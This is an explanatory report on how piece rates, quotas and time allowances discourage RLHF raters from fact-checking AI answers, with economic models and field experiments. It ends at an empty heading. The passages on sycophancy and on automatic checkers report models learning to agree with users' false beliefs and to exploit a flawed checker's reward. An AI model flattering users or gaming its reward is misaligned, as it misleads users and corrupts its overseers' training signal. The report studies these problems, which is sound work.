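# How pay and time limits affect whether human raters check AI answers

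## How rating work is organised, paid and timed

Companies that build chatbots pay people, called raters, to judge the chatbots' answers, then train later versions to produce answers like those rated highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Employers also use the terms annotators, labellers and taskers for raters. A rater typically reads a question and two or more answers, then records which answer is best.

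Raters can skim an answer, judging it from reading alone, or check it by testing its claims against a source, a calculation or a run of the code. Checking takes much longer, and whether raters are paid for the extra time depends on the terms of the job. If they aren't, they may approve false answers that read well, and those approvals are then used in training.

AI companies often buy this work through vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor. Lambert (2025), a researcher who has trained many models with human feedback, writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the customer and vendor first agree on detailed written instructions. The vendor then delivers judgements in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. A small contract costs around $500,000. Raters may not know which vendor they work for. When The Verge and New York Magazine investigated in 2023, most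 of the annotators they interviewed did not know that Remotasks, the site that gave them work, belonged to Scale AI.

### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened, and the model produces two answers. Answer A gives the right year, 1869, in a single line. Answer B is a paragraph on the canal's history that gives 1859, the year digging began. A rater who looks up the date will pick A, but one who skims may well pick B because it is fuller and sounds just as sure. This unit of work is a comparison, and its record consists of the question, the "chosen" answer and the "rejected" one. Some raters also mark how strong their preference is, but Lambert notes that training commonly reduces this rating to a win or loss.

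Many thousands of these records train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer raters would prefer. It gives each answer a score, r, and the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for contests between pairs, turns two scores into a probability:

`P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_B − r_A)))`

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. If answer B leads by two points, its chance is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, so an answer's accuracy affects its score only through those choices. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, since raters only had to prefer it to the alternative on the screen.

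In the last stage, the chatbot writes a large number of new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater has to read these answers. One wrong choice about the Suez Canal has almost no effect at this stage, because thousands of other choices outweigh it. But if raters regularly favour full, confident answers without checking them, the reward model can come to give such answers higher scores on every topic.

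The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models from 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairs, so one hasty ranking could affect 36 comparisons in the data. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons, which left no second label to check for mistakes. The team told contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness above helpfulness in the final evaluations. The labelling screen displayed the total time spent.

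Even so, training on human feedback made the model more accurate overall. On tasks where the answer should draw only on supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model they started from. The worry about unchecked answers is therefore about the errors that remain, and perhaps those that training adds, rather than about human feedback making models less truthful across the board.

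### What checking involves

Most adults can read a 500-word answer in about two minutes. To check it, a rater would have to:

- split the answer into separate claims, since one sentence often holds several;
- decide which claims the user would rely on;
- find a source that could settle each one, and the right passage within it;
- compare the passage with the claim, including dates, quantities and qualifications;
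- redo any arithmetic and run any code;
- consider whether the answer left out something important.

In a comparison, the rater then has a second answer to go through. A rater can read an answer straight through, but almost every item on this list requires opening another document, which also takes time to read.

*HAGRID* (2023) is a dataset of AI answers with supporting quotes attached. Four specialist annotators judged whether answers were useful and, separately, whether the quotes supported their claims. The second judgement took three to five times as long, even though the annotators already had the quotes in front of them. The project's budget was too small to cover every answer.

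Finding the evidence adds more time. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators in Japan checked 1,952 claims from AI answers. Each spent about three minutes per claim on average, with up to ten candidate web pages supplied. At that pace, an answer with 20 claims would take an hour. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) reports that freelancers took three to five minutes to label paragraphs containing 21 facts on average, or roughly nine to fourteen seconds a fact. They earned $2 per paragraph, but this comparison doesn't show that the piece rate made them faster, because the annotators in Japan also had to rate each claim's importance, record a web address and copy out the passage that settled it.

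Checking answers is slow even for people motivated to be careful. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) reports that its own researchers tried the whole process on ten examples and found it extremely time-consuming. They also struggled to agree on how to divide an answer into claims, which evidence to collect and whether the evidence supported the claim.

A rater doesn't need to check everything, and can check the Suez Canal question with one search. But checking three important claims at the Japanese pace would take about nine minutes, more than four times as long as reading the answer.

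### Who pays for the extra minutes

Pay schemes differ mainly in who bears the cost of the time spent checking. In a hypothetical job, skimming a comparison takes 10 minutes, checking it takes 30, and the going rate is $30 an hour.

| Scheme | Rule in this example | Rater who skims | Rater who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | A fixed $5 for each finished item, however long it takes | $30 an hour | $10 an hour |
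| Quota | The rater must finish 40 items in an eight-hour day to receive pay or keep the work | Finishes 48 | Finishes 16 and may lose the day's pay or the job |
| Uncapped hourly pay | $30 for every hour worked | $30 an hour | $30 an hour |
| Hourly pay with a time allowance | $30 an hour, but for no more than 10 minutes on any item | $30 an hour | $10 an hour |
| Bonus for quality | $5 an item, plus $5 if a reviewer or test finds the work good | $30 an hour without the bonus | $20 an hour with it |

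Under a time allowance, which some employers call average estimated time or handling time, a rater who overruns is paid the same as under a piece rate, even though the contract says "hourly". Some terms are harsher. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a contractor whose client cut the time per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over.

The bonus in the table narrows the pay gap between checking and skimming, but it would have to reach $10 to close it. The employer would also need a way to tell good work from bad, such as gold questions, which are items with known answers mixed in with the ordinary work. Under uncapped hourly pay, the rater loses no money by checking, but the employer pays $15 for an item that used to cost $5, and so has a reason to start monitoring how long raters take.

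Piece rates can be very low. For a human study in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), researchers paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, one cent per comparison. To earn $10 in an hour, a worker would have had to complete a comparison every 3.6 seconds, which is too little time to check a fact. This was an academic evaluation, so it is weak evidence of what commercial vendors pay for training data.

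### The case for paying by the hour

Mercor, which recruits professionals to train and grade models for AI labs, advises its customers to pay by the hour, at least at first. In its guide to incentive structures, it argues that raters paid per task rush, skim the instructions and do the minimum needed to stay out of trouble. It adds that they avoid long or difficult tasks, so the finished data contains too many easy ones. Per-task prices also have to be renegotiated, because instructions change constantly during a project and each change alters how long a task takes. Mercor considers a 10% saving on the cost of an example trivial compared with the cost of retraining a model on better data.

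Mercor concedes in its guide that per-task pricing rewards vendors for becoming more efficient and lets the customer know what each item costs. It also admits that hourly raters have no incentive to be quick, and that a vendor paid by the hour may recommend people who are more qualified and expensive than the job requires. To address these problems, it suggests careful hiring, work that people find meaningful, and monitoring each rater's speed.

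Mercor also describes several hybrid pay schemes. A cap on paid time per task discourages dawdling, but it also discourages raters from taking complex tasks that would exceed the cap. Bonuses for volume can bring back the rushing that hourly pay was meant to prevent. Pay that varies with quality needs an objective measure of quality, and raters will dispute it.

All of this is plausible, but the guide relies on experience and reasoning and includes no measurements. Mercor also has a direct interest in the conclusion, because it sells hourly labour on a "cost-plus" basis. It takes a fixed percentage of what the raters earn, so its revenue rises when they work more hours at higher rates.

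Another vendor, micro1, also holds that hourly pay encourages double-checking and per-task pay encourages rushing. It adds that a lab can pay the vendor per task while the vendor pays its raters by the hour. The vendor then profits from telling raters to hurry, so an hourly wage doesn't prove that they have time to check. Pareto, also a vendor, takes the opposite view. Its article *Should You Pay Per Task or By Hour?* argues that expert labellers prefer per-task pay, but acknowledges that published research points the other way. Experts' preference for a form of pay doesn't show that it makes them careful, and vendors' advice is not enough to establish either.

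### The work in 2026

Raters now range from casual generalists to highly paid professionals. The job board AITraining.jobs reported a median advertised rate of $50 an hour on 5 December 2026, with a typical range of $35 to $150 (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026). PYMNTS, citing Bloomberg, reports offers of up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys and $170 for some physicists.

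Other figures are much lower. *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, from the Swedish business site Dagens PS, uses salary data compiled by Mercor to give an average of $31 an hour for AI trainers and $12 to $25 for simple tasks. It also mentions workers who report earning as little as €3 an hour. Pay varies by location too. In *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour*, Cook cites the news site Rest of World, which found that Scale AI's Outlier platform advertises at most $7.50 an hour for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Cook calls this the same work as the doctors', though medical training presumably accounts for part of the gap.

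An advertised hourly rate doesn't show how long a rater gets for each item, but the price per item gives a rough idea. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference label in 2026 at around $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. At $50 an hour, $1 pays for 72 seconds of a rater's time and $10 pays for twelve minutes, before the vendor takes its share. A rater could read two 500-word answers and check a couple of claims in twelve minutes, but couldn't even read both answers in 72 seconds.

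Lambert estimates that a label from an AI model costs less than a cent, and machines now do much of the rating work. For mathematics and code, a program can often compare the result with a known answer or run tests, so training doesn't need a rater. For other tasks, an AI judge can choose between two answers instead of a human. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while AI labels are consistent but introduce systematic biases into the model trained on them.

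A third approach replaces the overall verdict with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question. A grader marks each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of the marks, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026). The grader can be a person, but in training it is often a model. *Autorubric* (2026) tested this on 402 prompts with about seven expert-curated yes-or-no criteria each. The model grader cost about $12 for the whole training run. Scores improved most on style, phrasing and format, while some criteria about content and facts remained unresolved.

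Training still uses human judgement of factual answers at several points. Labs still buy human comparisons, and Lambert reports that they treat the data as a competitive advantage. The mix of human and AI labels behind the latest models is not public. Some research favours sending the hardest items to people and the rest to an AI judge, which leaves raters with the answers that take longest to check. Professionals write difficult questions in their own fields and correct the model's replies. People also supply the benchmarks and known answers that developers use to measure everything else.

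Experts who write criteria or reference answers have particular influence because a model may apply their work thousands of times. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model drafts the criteria from a reference answer and marks critical facts as essential. If the reference answer contains a wrong figure that nobody checked, that figure can become an essential criterion, and the grader will mark down every answer that gives the correct one.

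## What economic theory predicts when checking is unpaid

An employer can easily count the comparisons a rater finishes but can't easily tell which ones the rater checked. Economists analyse such situations with principal-agent models, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) for work it can only partly observe. Applied to rating, these models predict that paying per comparison (a piece rate) will produce too little checking. The shortfall depends on how often someone audits the work, what else the rater could do with the time, and how much the rater cares about being right.

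### Paying only for what the employer can count

Earlier models mostly treated effort as a single quantity, so stronger incentives produced more of it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) let the agent divide attention among several tasks, or among several aspects of one task. Pay then affects where the agent's attention goes as well as how much attention the agent gives. The paper's opening example is a dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Critics expected such pay to shift lessons towards the basic skills tested, at the expense of curiosity, creative thinking and communication. Piece rates raise the same problem in a factory. If volume is easy to measure and quality isn't, workers may produce more items of lower quality.

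In the simplest version of the model, a rater divides attention between finishing comparisons and checking facts, which are equally tiring per minute. Pay is `w = αx + β`, where `x` is the number of finished comparisons, `α` is the payment for each one and `β` is a fixed wage. If `α` is above zero, finishing comparisons earns money and checking doesn't, so the rater stops checking. Lowering `α` reduces the reward for speed but still doesn't reward checking. The financial reason to neglect checking disappears only when `α` is zero.

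Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people take some pleasure in work up to a limit, and need incentives only to go beyond it. On this assumption, a rater on a fixed wage will still work up to that limit. Within it, the rater doesn't mind how the time is divided and will follow instructions, including an instruction to check.

Holmström and Milgrom (1991) prove that when a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not attention to detail, the best linear contract is a fixed wage, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. But the proof assumes that the job is worthless without any attention to detail. That assumption is too strong for rating, because a rater who skims can still tell a relevant answer from an irrelevant one. An employer who mainly wants that judgement could sensibly choose a piece rate and accept that nobody checks the facts.

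The prediction also assumes that checking and finishing items compete for the rater's attention. In a more general version of the model, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the case for rewarding the measured task is stronger if work on one task makes another easier. For example, a rater who has to write a reason for each choice may find the writing easier after looking up the facts.

According to the theory, besides paying for checking directly, an employer can reduce the reward for speed or monitor quality closely, as manufacturers that use piece rates often do. It can also give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another. For example, a vendor might pay one group per comparison to judge style and another by the hour to check facts. Holmstrom and Milgrom concede, however, that employers can't always separate speed from attention to detail, and a rater comparing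 two answers gives one verdict that covers both style and facts.

Their supporting evidence comes from how companies organise sales forces and fast-food restaurants. It fits the theory but doesn't show how much quality falls under a piece rate. Later researchers have measured that drop in trials of pay schemes.

### What it costs a rater to check

An invented example illustrates how large the incentive to skim can be. Suppose a rater earns $2.50 per comparison, and each comparison takes 3 minutes to skim or 12 minutes to check. In an hour, the rater could earn $50 by skimming 20 comparisons or $12.50 by checking five.

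Hourly pay with a time allowance can be worse for the careful rater. If the rate is $20 an hour, with no more than 5 paid minutes per item, a rater who spends 12 minutes checking each item earns $1.67 per item, or $8.33 an hour. A rater who skims stays within the allowance and earns the full $20 an hour.

A quota limits checking even if the rater is willing to give up money. With 60 items in a 7.5-hour day, the rater has an average of 7.5 minutes per item, and so can check 30 and must skim the other 30. A sensible rater would check the answers that look doubtful, which are unlikely to include false answers that read well.

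Now suppose the employer audits some of the piece-rate work and imposes a penalty when an item fails. Checking takes nine extra minutes, in which the rater could have skimmed three more items and earned $7.50. It pays only if it saves more than that in expected penalties:

`audit probability × added risk of failing the audit × penalty > earnings forgone`

The added risk is how much more likely an audited item is to fail if the rater skimmed it instead of checking it. It may be small, because a rater who skims will often pick the better answer anyway. With a 5% chance of an audit and an added risk of 20 percentage points, skimming leads to an average of one extra penalty per 100 items (0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01). The penalty must therefore be $750, the pay for 300 items, for checking to break even.

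That figure assumes the rater could earn the $7.50 without risk, perhaps on another vendor's project that nobody audits. If the rater instead skimmed three more items under the same audit, those could fail too. Twelve minutes of skimming would then expose four items to an audit, so the break-even penalty would drop to $187.50, which is still the pay for 75 items. This assumes that checked work never fails.

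Large penalties also hurt careful raters, who make mistakes too. If checked work fails 5% of audits and skimmed work fails 25%, the gap is still 20 points, but a $750 penalty costs the careful rater an average of $1.88 out of every $2.50 earned. Few people would accept those terms unless the employer raised the piece rate, and then raters would give up more earnings by checking.

If the penalty is dismissal, its size depends on how much the rater could earn elsewhere and how much work is left. A rater who earns $50 an hour by skimming and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere loses $750 if dismissed with 25 hours of work left. If the project is due to end the next day, dismissal costs the rater very little.

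Scarce tasks can reduce the penalty needed to encourage checking. Suppose only five items arrive each hour. A rater who skims them earns $12.50 in 15 minutes and then waits, while one who checks them earns the same amount over the full hour. If the rater has no other use for the waiting time, checking costs nothing and even a small penalty is enough. If the rater values free time at $10 an hour, the nine extra minutes spent checking each item cost $1.50 and the break-even penalty is $150. But scarcity has the opposite effect when raters share a queue, because those who skim can claim more of the items.

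Caring about accuracy also lowers the penalty needed to make a rater check. A rater willing to give up $3 to get an item right needs only another $4.50 in expected penalties, so the required penalty falls from $750 to $450. A rater willing to give up $7.50 needs no penalty, but gives up three items' pay for each item checked. Under uncapped hourly pay, even a rater who cares only slightly about accuracy will check. Piece rates may also affect who stays in the job, because a rater who insists on checking earns a quarter as much as one who skims.

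### Monitoring a rater who guesses

The break-even formula treats the audit as fixed, whereas *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses how an employer should monitor raters and tie pay to the results. In its model, a rater considers each item carefully with probability η and otherwise chooses as if tossing a coin. The employer wants to know η but can't observe it.

An employer can estimate how carefully a rater works by having an expert judge some of the same items and counting how often the two agree. This works poorly when careful people disagree. Suppose 70% of careful raters would prefer answer A, and the expert also has a 70% chance of preferring it. A fully careful rater then agrees with the expert only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 50% for someone who tosses a coin. The employer needs many items to tell the two raters apart.

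Liu and colleagues used four sets of preference data to calculate how many items an employer would have to inspect to tell careful raters from careless ones. On three of them, the employer would need to inspect between 100 and 500 items per rater to reduce the combined risk of passing a careless rater and failing a careful one to a reasonable level. Even that range depends on the auditor knowing how likely people are to prefer each answer. If a rater labels 1,000 items a week, an expert would have to redo a large share of them, and the employer might as well have the expert do the labelling. The fourth dataset needed far fewer inspections because most of its preferences were clear. Comparisons between a true and a false answer should be closer to the fourth dataset, provided the expert checks the facts.

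Their alternative is to show raters some of their own items again and see whether they make the same choice. The chance of a match is:

`P(match) = 1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2`

Here, δ allows for careful raters who change their minds. If δ is 0.02, a fully careful rater matches 99% of the time, one who is careful on 40% of items matches about 70%, and one who always tosses a coin matches 50%. The method needs no expert and works even if raters legitimately disagree. In comparisons by Liu and colleagues, it beat the theoretical best for expert monitoring over a wide range of sample sizes, especially where opinion was evenly divided.

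The formula assumes that a rater who was careful with an item the first time will be careful with it again. If the rater instead makes a new decision each time about whether to be careful, the 70% falls to 58%, and the employer will underestimate how much careful work the rater does.

The method also requires careful people to be consistent, which they may not be on some questions. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found systematic inconsistency in two datasets of human feedback. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But many of those prompts called for value judgements, on which people may have no settled view. Raters who look up a fact, such as the opening date of the Suez Canal, should give the same answer each time.

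Liu and colleagues then compare two ways of turning match rates into pay. A pass/fail contract adds a fixed bonus if the rater reaches a set number of matches, while a linear contract pays a little more for each match. They measure how much worse off the employer is under each contract than if it could observe carefulness directly. For a large number of repeated items, n, this loss shrinks in proportion to `1/√(n log n)` under a pass/fail contract and `1/n` under a linear one. Going from 100 repeated items to 400 would cut the loss to about 44% of its original size under pass/fail pay and to 25% under linear pay.

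The difference between pass/fail and linear bonuses comes from risk. An unlucky run of mismatches can cost a careful rater all of a pass/fail bonus but only a small part of a linear one, and the employer has to compensate raters for that risk. Liu and colleagues prove that no other kind of contract can improve on the linear rate, but this result is about large samples, so it doesn't settle which contract is better for a short test.

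If raters don't mind risk, a suitable linear contract reaches the ideal outcome no matter how few items the employer tests. The $750 penalty relies on the same idea, that rare audits can work if enough money depends on them. The result holds only if the employer can make pay vary as much as it likes, which it can't do for a rater earning $12.50 an hour.

### Random mistakes and a shared lean

A rater who skims may prefer the answer that reads better, as in the Suez Canal example, rather than choose at random. The figures here are only assumptions. Experiments on hurried judgement test how common this preference is.

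Suppose every comparison pairs a true answer with a more fluent false one. Raters check 40% of the items, and the true answer wins 95% of those. The overall win rate then depends on what raters do with the other 60%. The last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula to convert that rate into a lead in the reward model's score.

| How raters treat the other 60% | How often the true answer wins overall | Lead of the true answer in the reward model's score |
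|---|---|---|
| They check these too | 95% | 2.94 |
| They toss a coin | 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 50% = 68% | 0.75 |
| They pick the fluent false answer 80% of the time | 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 20% = 50% | 0 |

If raters toss a coin on the items they don't check, the true answer's lead shrinks as they check fewer items. Even when they check very few, though, the true answer still wins slightly more than half of the comparisons. If raters instead lean towards the more fluent answer, the true answer in this example wins most comparisons only when they check more than 40% of the items. If they check only 30%, it wins 42.5% of the time and the reward model learns to score the false answer higher.

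The two kinds of error affect the reward model differently because it is trained to predict raters' choices from features of the answers. Random choices are unrelated to the text, so over thousands of comparisons they favour fluent and plain answers about equally often, and the checked items determine which answers score higher. Choices based on fluency correlate with features such as length, confident wording and tidy structure, so the reward model learns to score those features higher.

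Collecting more labels doesn't correct a bias that raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) show this with a formula in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. If a fraction `f` of labels comes from raters whose preferences have shifted by `s`, the average preference shifts by `f × s`, however many labels the employer buys. The paper offers a hypothesis about raters under psychological strain and uses illustrative numbers, but the same arithmetic applies to any shared bias.

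Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also show how later training can magnify a small shift. If the share of raters who prefer an answer rises from 50% to 53%, its score lead rises by 0.12. Training a chatbot on those scores then multiplies the odds that it gives that answer by `exp(0.12/λ)`, where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. This result assumes ideal training, and they note that nobody has measured the size of the effect in real systems.

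### Evidence on how training handles each kind of error

Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of comparisons. Accuracy largely held up until they had swapped 30% to 40%. With 30% swapped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the model and dataset, and their predictions moved towards 50% but did not reverse. The rater in the coin-tossing example, who guesses on 60% of items, gets about half of those wrong. That is about 30% of all items, the lower end of the 30% to 40% range.

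Those models are old, but a newer one behaved similarly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model scored 0.80 on a standard benchmark when 25% of its training labels were randomised, close to its score with clean labels. With 50% randomised, it scored 0.76. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

The closest evidence on shared leans concerns sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if the Bradley-Terry model fits raters' choices, the direction of their average lean determines whether the reward model favours agreement or correction. The average uses log-odds, which give extra weight to one-sided results, so a few comparisons in which nearly everyone rejects the agreeable answer can outweigh many that it wins narrowly. For fluent falsehoods, this suggests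 that a few well-checked comparisons could have a large influence if the raters who check them almost all agree.

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user expressed a false belief. For roughly 30% to 40% of these prompts, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected the mistake. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers led to more agreement with the false belief on those prompts and more corrections on the others. This supports the idea that training amplifies whatever the reward model favours, but it doesn't show that unpaid checking caused the bias, and a bias towards agreement is different from a bias towards fluency.

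Research on automatic checkers, which mark answers in training without a human rater, shows a similar contrast. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and found that random errors mostly slow learning, though they sometimes also lower final accuracy. The worst damage came from wrong acceptances that the model could learn to trigger. In one set of arithmetic experiments, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" cut the model's success rate from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a similar flaw worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it. Human raters are less predictable than a program, so their errors may do less damage. But a language model can easily learn to write fluently, so it could exploit raters' preference for fluency.

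Raters' preference for fluent answers does less harm if those answers are usually accurate. The 80% figure applies only to comparisons in which the false answer reads better. In the rest, raters who skim may pick the accurate answer just because it reads better. The reward model would then be accurate on most questions, and its errors would mostly involve well-written false answers, which users are least likely to notice.

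### Why a steady lean passes a consistency test

Repeating items exposes a rater who picks between two answers at random, because about half of the repeated choices won't match. It doesn't expose a rater who prefers fluent answers, since the same text is likely to make the same impression twice. A rater who always picks the fuller, more confident answer will match on every repeat and get a perfect score for care from the formula.

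Even an inconsistent preference for fluent answers raises a rater's match rate. A rater who checks nothing but independently picks the fluent answer 80% of the time matches on 68% of repeated items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The rater who checks 40% of items and guesses at random on the rest matches on about 70%, so the employer could hardly tell the two apart on this measure.

A bonus for consistency may therefore encourage skimming. A rater could earn the full bonus by always choosing the longer answer, which takes less effort than checking and less time than trying to remember earlier choices. Liu and colleagues' model leaves out this possibility because its careless raters can only guess. Ghafouri and colleagues note more generally that consistency checks alone can't detect someone who steadily applies the wrong criterion, such as an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative".

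An expert who checks the facts would quickly notice that a rater favours fluent answers if the audit used comparisons in which the fluent answer is false. If the expert picks the true answer 95% of the time, a rater who always checks would agree with the expert on about 90% of these comparisons, and one who always skims would agree on only 23%, well below the 50% expected from random guessing. On 12 such comparisons, that is about 11 matches against three. If the expert also skims, and picks the fluent answer 80% of the time as the skimming rater does, the careful rater matches the expert 23% of the time and the skimmer 68%. Checking then makes a rater more likely to fail the audit, and a larger penalty for failing discourages checking further.

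The expert also has to find comparisons that contain a fluent false answer. If one in ten does, finding 12 means auditing about 120, which would take 24 hours at 12 minutes each. An employer can avoid this search by planting gold questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), a follow-up to the work of Liu and colleagues, applies the same kind of principal-agent model to these questions.

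## Experiments on pay schemes and the quality of work

The theory predicts that paying for volume will lower any aspect of quality the employer can't see. Researchers have tested this on factory workers, data-entry interns, farm labourers and people doing small jobs online. None of these workers rated AI answers, so applying the results to rating takes some inference. Paying for volume lowered quality in some trials, as predicted, but made no difference in others and raised it in a few.

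### A volume bonus in Chinese factories

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports one of the clearest tests, which involved 126 workers in five factories in Fujian, China. The workers packed clocks, fitted components and did similar jobs by hand. The researchers chose these jobs because managers counted each worker's output but knew little about its quality. The factories inspected no more than 5% of the goods and did not record who had made the faulty ones.

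For about a day, each worker could earn a bonus for every unit above an hourly target that averaged 24% above normal output. For another day, the same worker got a letter of encouragement and no bonus. Half the workers had the bonus first and half had the letter first. Throughout, inspectors secretly counted the defects in everything the workers made.

With the bonus, workers produced about 16% more per hour than with the letter alone, and their defect rate rose by 72%. The 72% figure needs some care because it was calculated on a logarithmic scale. About a quarter of the hours had no defects, so Hong and colleagues had to replace the zeros with a tiny number. They report that the choice of number didn't affect the result. But the simple average defect rate rose by much less, from 1.2% of possible defects to 1.6%, and the evidence for that rise is weaker (p = 0.06). The factories still benefited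 overall, because the extra output more than made up for the extra defects.

The bonus clearly lowered quality only among workers on hourly pay, whose output rose by 29% and defect rate by 97%. Workers already on piece rates produced just 3.7% more, with no detectable change in defects. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers were already close to their limit. The quality of their work may also have slipped long before the trial began, leaving little room for a new bonus to reduce it further. The trial can't settle this, because the factories had chosen their own pay systems and the jobs differed. *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality* (Heywood, Siebert and Wei, 2013) notes that when a shoe manufacturer abandoned piece rates, its quality and profits improved even though productivity fell, which points towards an earlier decline.

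In the Fujian factories, the letter alone raised output by about 9% with no clear increase in each worker's defects. This suggests that workers could speed up somewhat without becoming careless, unless they earned money for each extra unit. The closest equivalent of that incentive in rating work is a volume bonus on top of hourly pay, which Mercor also warns against.

### When someone can see the errors

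Hossain and List tried a volume bonus in one of the same factories, on jobs whose quality managers could observe, and quality didn't suffer, according to Hong and colleagues. Hong and colleagues also mention a company that paid its fitters for each car windscreen they installed. Fitters had to replace faulty windscreens at their own cost, so rushing could lose them money. Heywood and colleagues report a similar rule in a tree-thinning trial, where workers on a piece rate had to redo any sampled trees that fell below standard. These workers thinned more trees than workers on an hourly wage, and did it just as well.

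A trial with academic referees comes closer to judging AI answers. Chetty, Saez and Sandor paid referees at the *Journal of Public Economics* for submitting their reports before a deadline. According to Hong and colleagues, the referees became much faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before. Their anonymous reports to the papers' authors became slightly shorter. Shorter reports aren't necessarily worse, but this was the only possible loss in quality, and it occurred in the anonymous part of the work.

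A vendor normally knows which rater made each choice, just as the editor knew who the referees were. But a rater may submit only a click, without the written reasons that allowed the editor to notice when a referee's reasoning was thin.

Rewarding one measure doesn't always harm the rest, even when the employer isn't watching closely. Holmstrom and Milgrom opened with the example of performance pay for teachers. Hong and colleagues report that in a trial of such pay in India, pupils did better on the rewarded measures and no worse on the others. Good teaching in one subject may help with the next, but checking a fact rarely makes a rater's next comparison quicker.

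### Piece rates with checks and fines

Heywood and colleagues varied the amount of checking as well as the pay. They ran an internship in Shenzhen in which 59 students typed up survey questionnaires for 17 working days. Another firm had already entered and verified the same data, so a computer could find nearly every mistake. They assigned the students by lot to a morning or an afternoon shift. Each day, morning workers had a 50% chance of being checked and afternoon workers had a 10% chance, though neither group knew that the rates differed.

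For the first seven days, everyone earned a fixed 50 yuan a day, and supervisors reprimanded anyone whose work failed a check. After that, everyone earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, minus a fine for mistakes on days when a supervisor checked their work. A student who entered 50 questionnaires with mistakes in 4% of the entries would earn 60 yuan on an unchecked day and 56.40 yuan on a checked one.

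Under the piece rate, the afternoon shift entered more data and made more mistakes, which matches the simple prediction. The morning shift made fewer mistakes and entered about as much as before. Checking had achieved less during the fixed-pay period, when no money depended on it. In that period, the closely checked students made as many mistakes as the others and entered less data, perhaps because the supervision demotivated them.

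Mornings may differ from afternoons for other reasons. Everyone also changed pay scheme on the same day, so practice could explain part of the change, though it is unlikely to have made one shift more accurate and the other less accurate. A field experiment at a fundraising call centre, which Heywood and colleagues also cite, likewise found that workers cheated less when they were monitored more closely.

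The fines in Shenzhen were small, averaging 1.80 yuan a day for the student in the example when the chance of a check was 50% and 0.36 yuan when it was 10%. The penalty in the earlier rating example had to be hundreds of dollars, partly because looking up a fact takes much longer than rereading a typed entry. The computer also caught nearly every mistake on a checked day, whereas a skimmed comparison often passes an audit. The students needed an internship certificate for their degrees, so they may have cared more about a bad record than about the fine.

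Students who found the work meaningful made fewer mistakes and entered nearly 700 more words a day. Students who had expected better pay worked faster and made more mistakes than their colleagues when checking was loose, but made fewer mistakes when it was close. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that workers who care about accuracy need less of a penalty.

An employer can also penalise mistakes by taking up workers' time. Guiteras and Jack (2017), in *Productivity in Piece-Rate Labor Markets*, hired day labourers in 12 Malawian villages to sort mixed beans into eight categories. Each worker named the lowest piece rate they would accept, then drew the actual rate at random from five possibilities and worked only if it was at least that high. For a randomly chosen half of the workers, an inspector checked a handful of beans from each of two categories in every batch. If either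 handful contained three or more mistakes, the worker had to correct the batch before receiving another one, and so lost earning time.

Workers under inspection were slower and more accurate. They didn't ask for a higher piece rate, even though inspection made the money harder to earn. Guiteras and Jack calculate that the most profitable contract for the employer combined inspection with low piece rates, and they take this as a sign that the workers had little bargaining power. A pay scheme that protects quality may therefore leave workers worse off.

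Sending back bad batches would suit rating less well than bean sorting, which is also a kind of labelling, because rating errors are harder to spot. An inspector can see a misplaced bean in a handful, but a vendor would have to check the facts itself before sending back a bad comparison between two plausible answers.

### Paying online workers for correct answers

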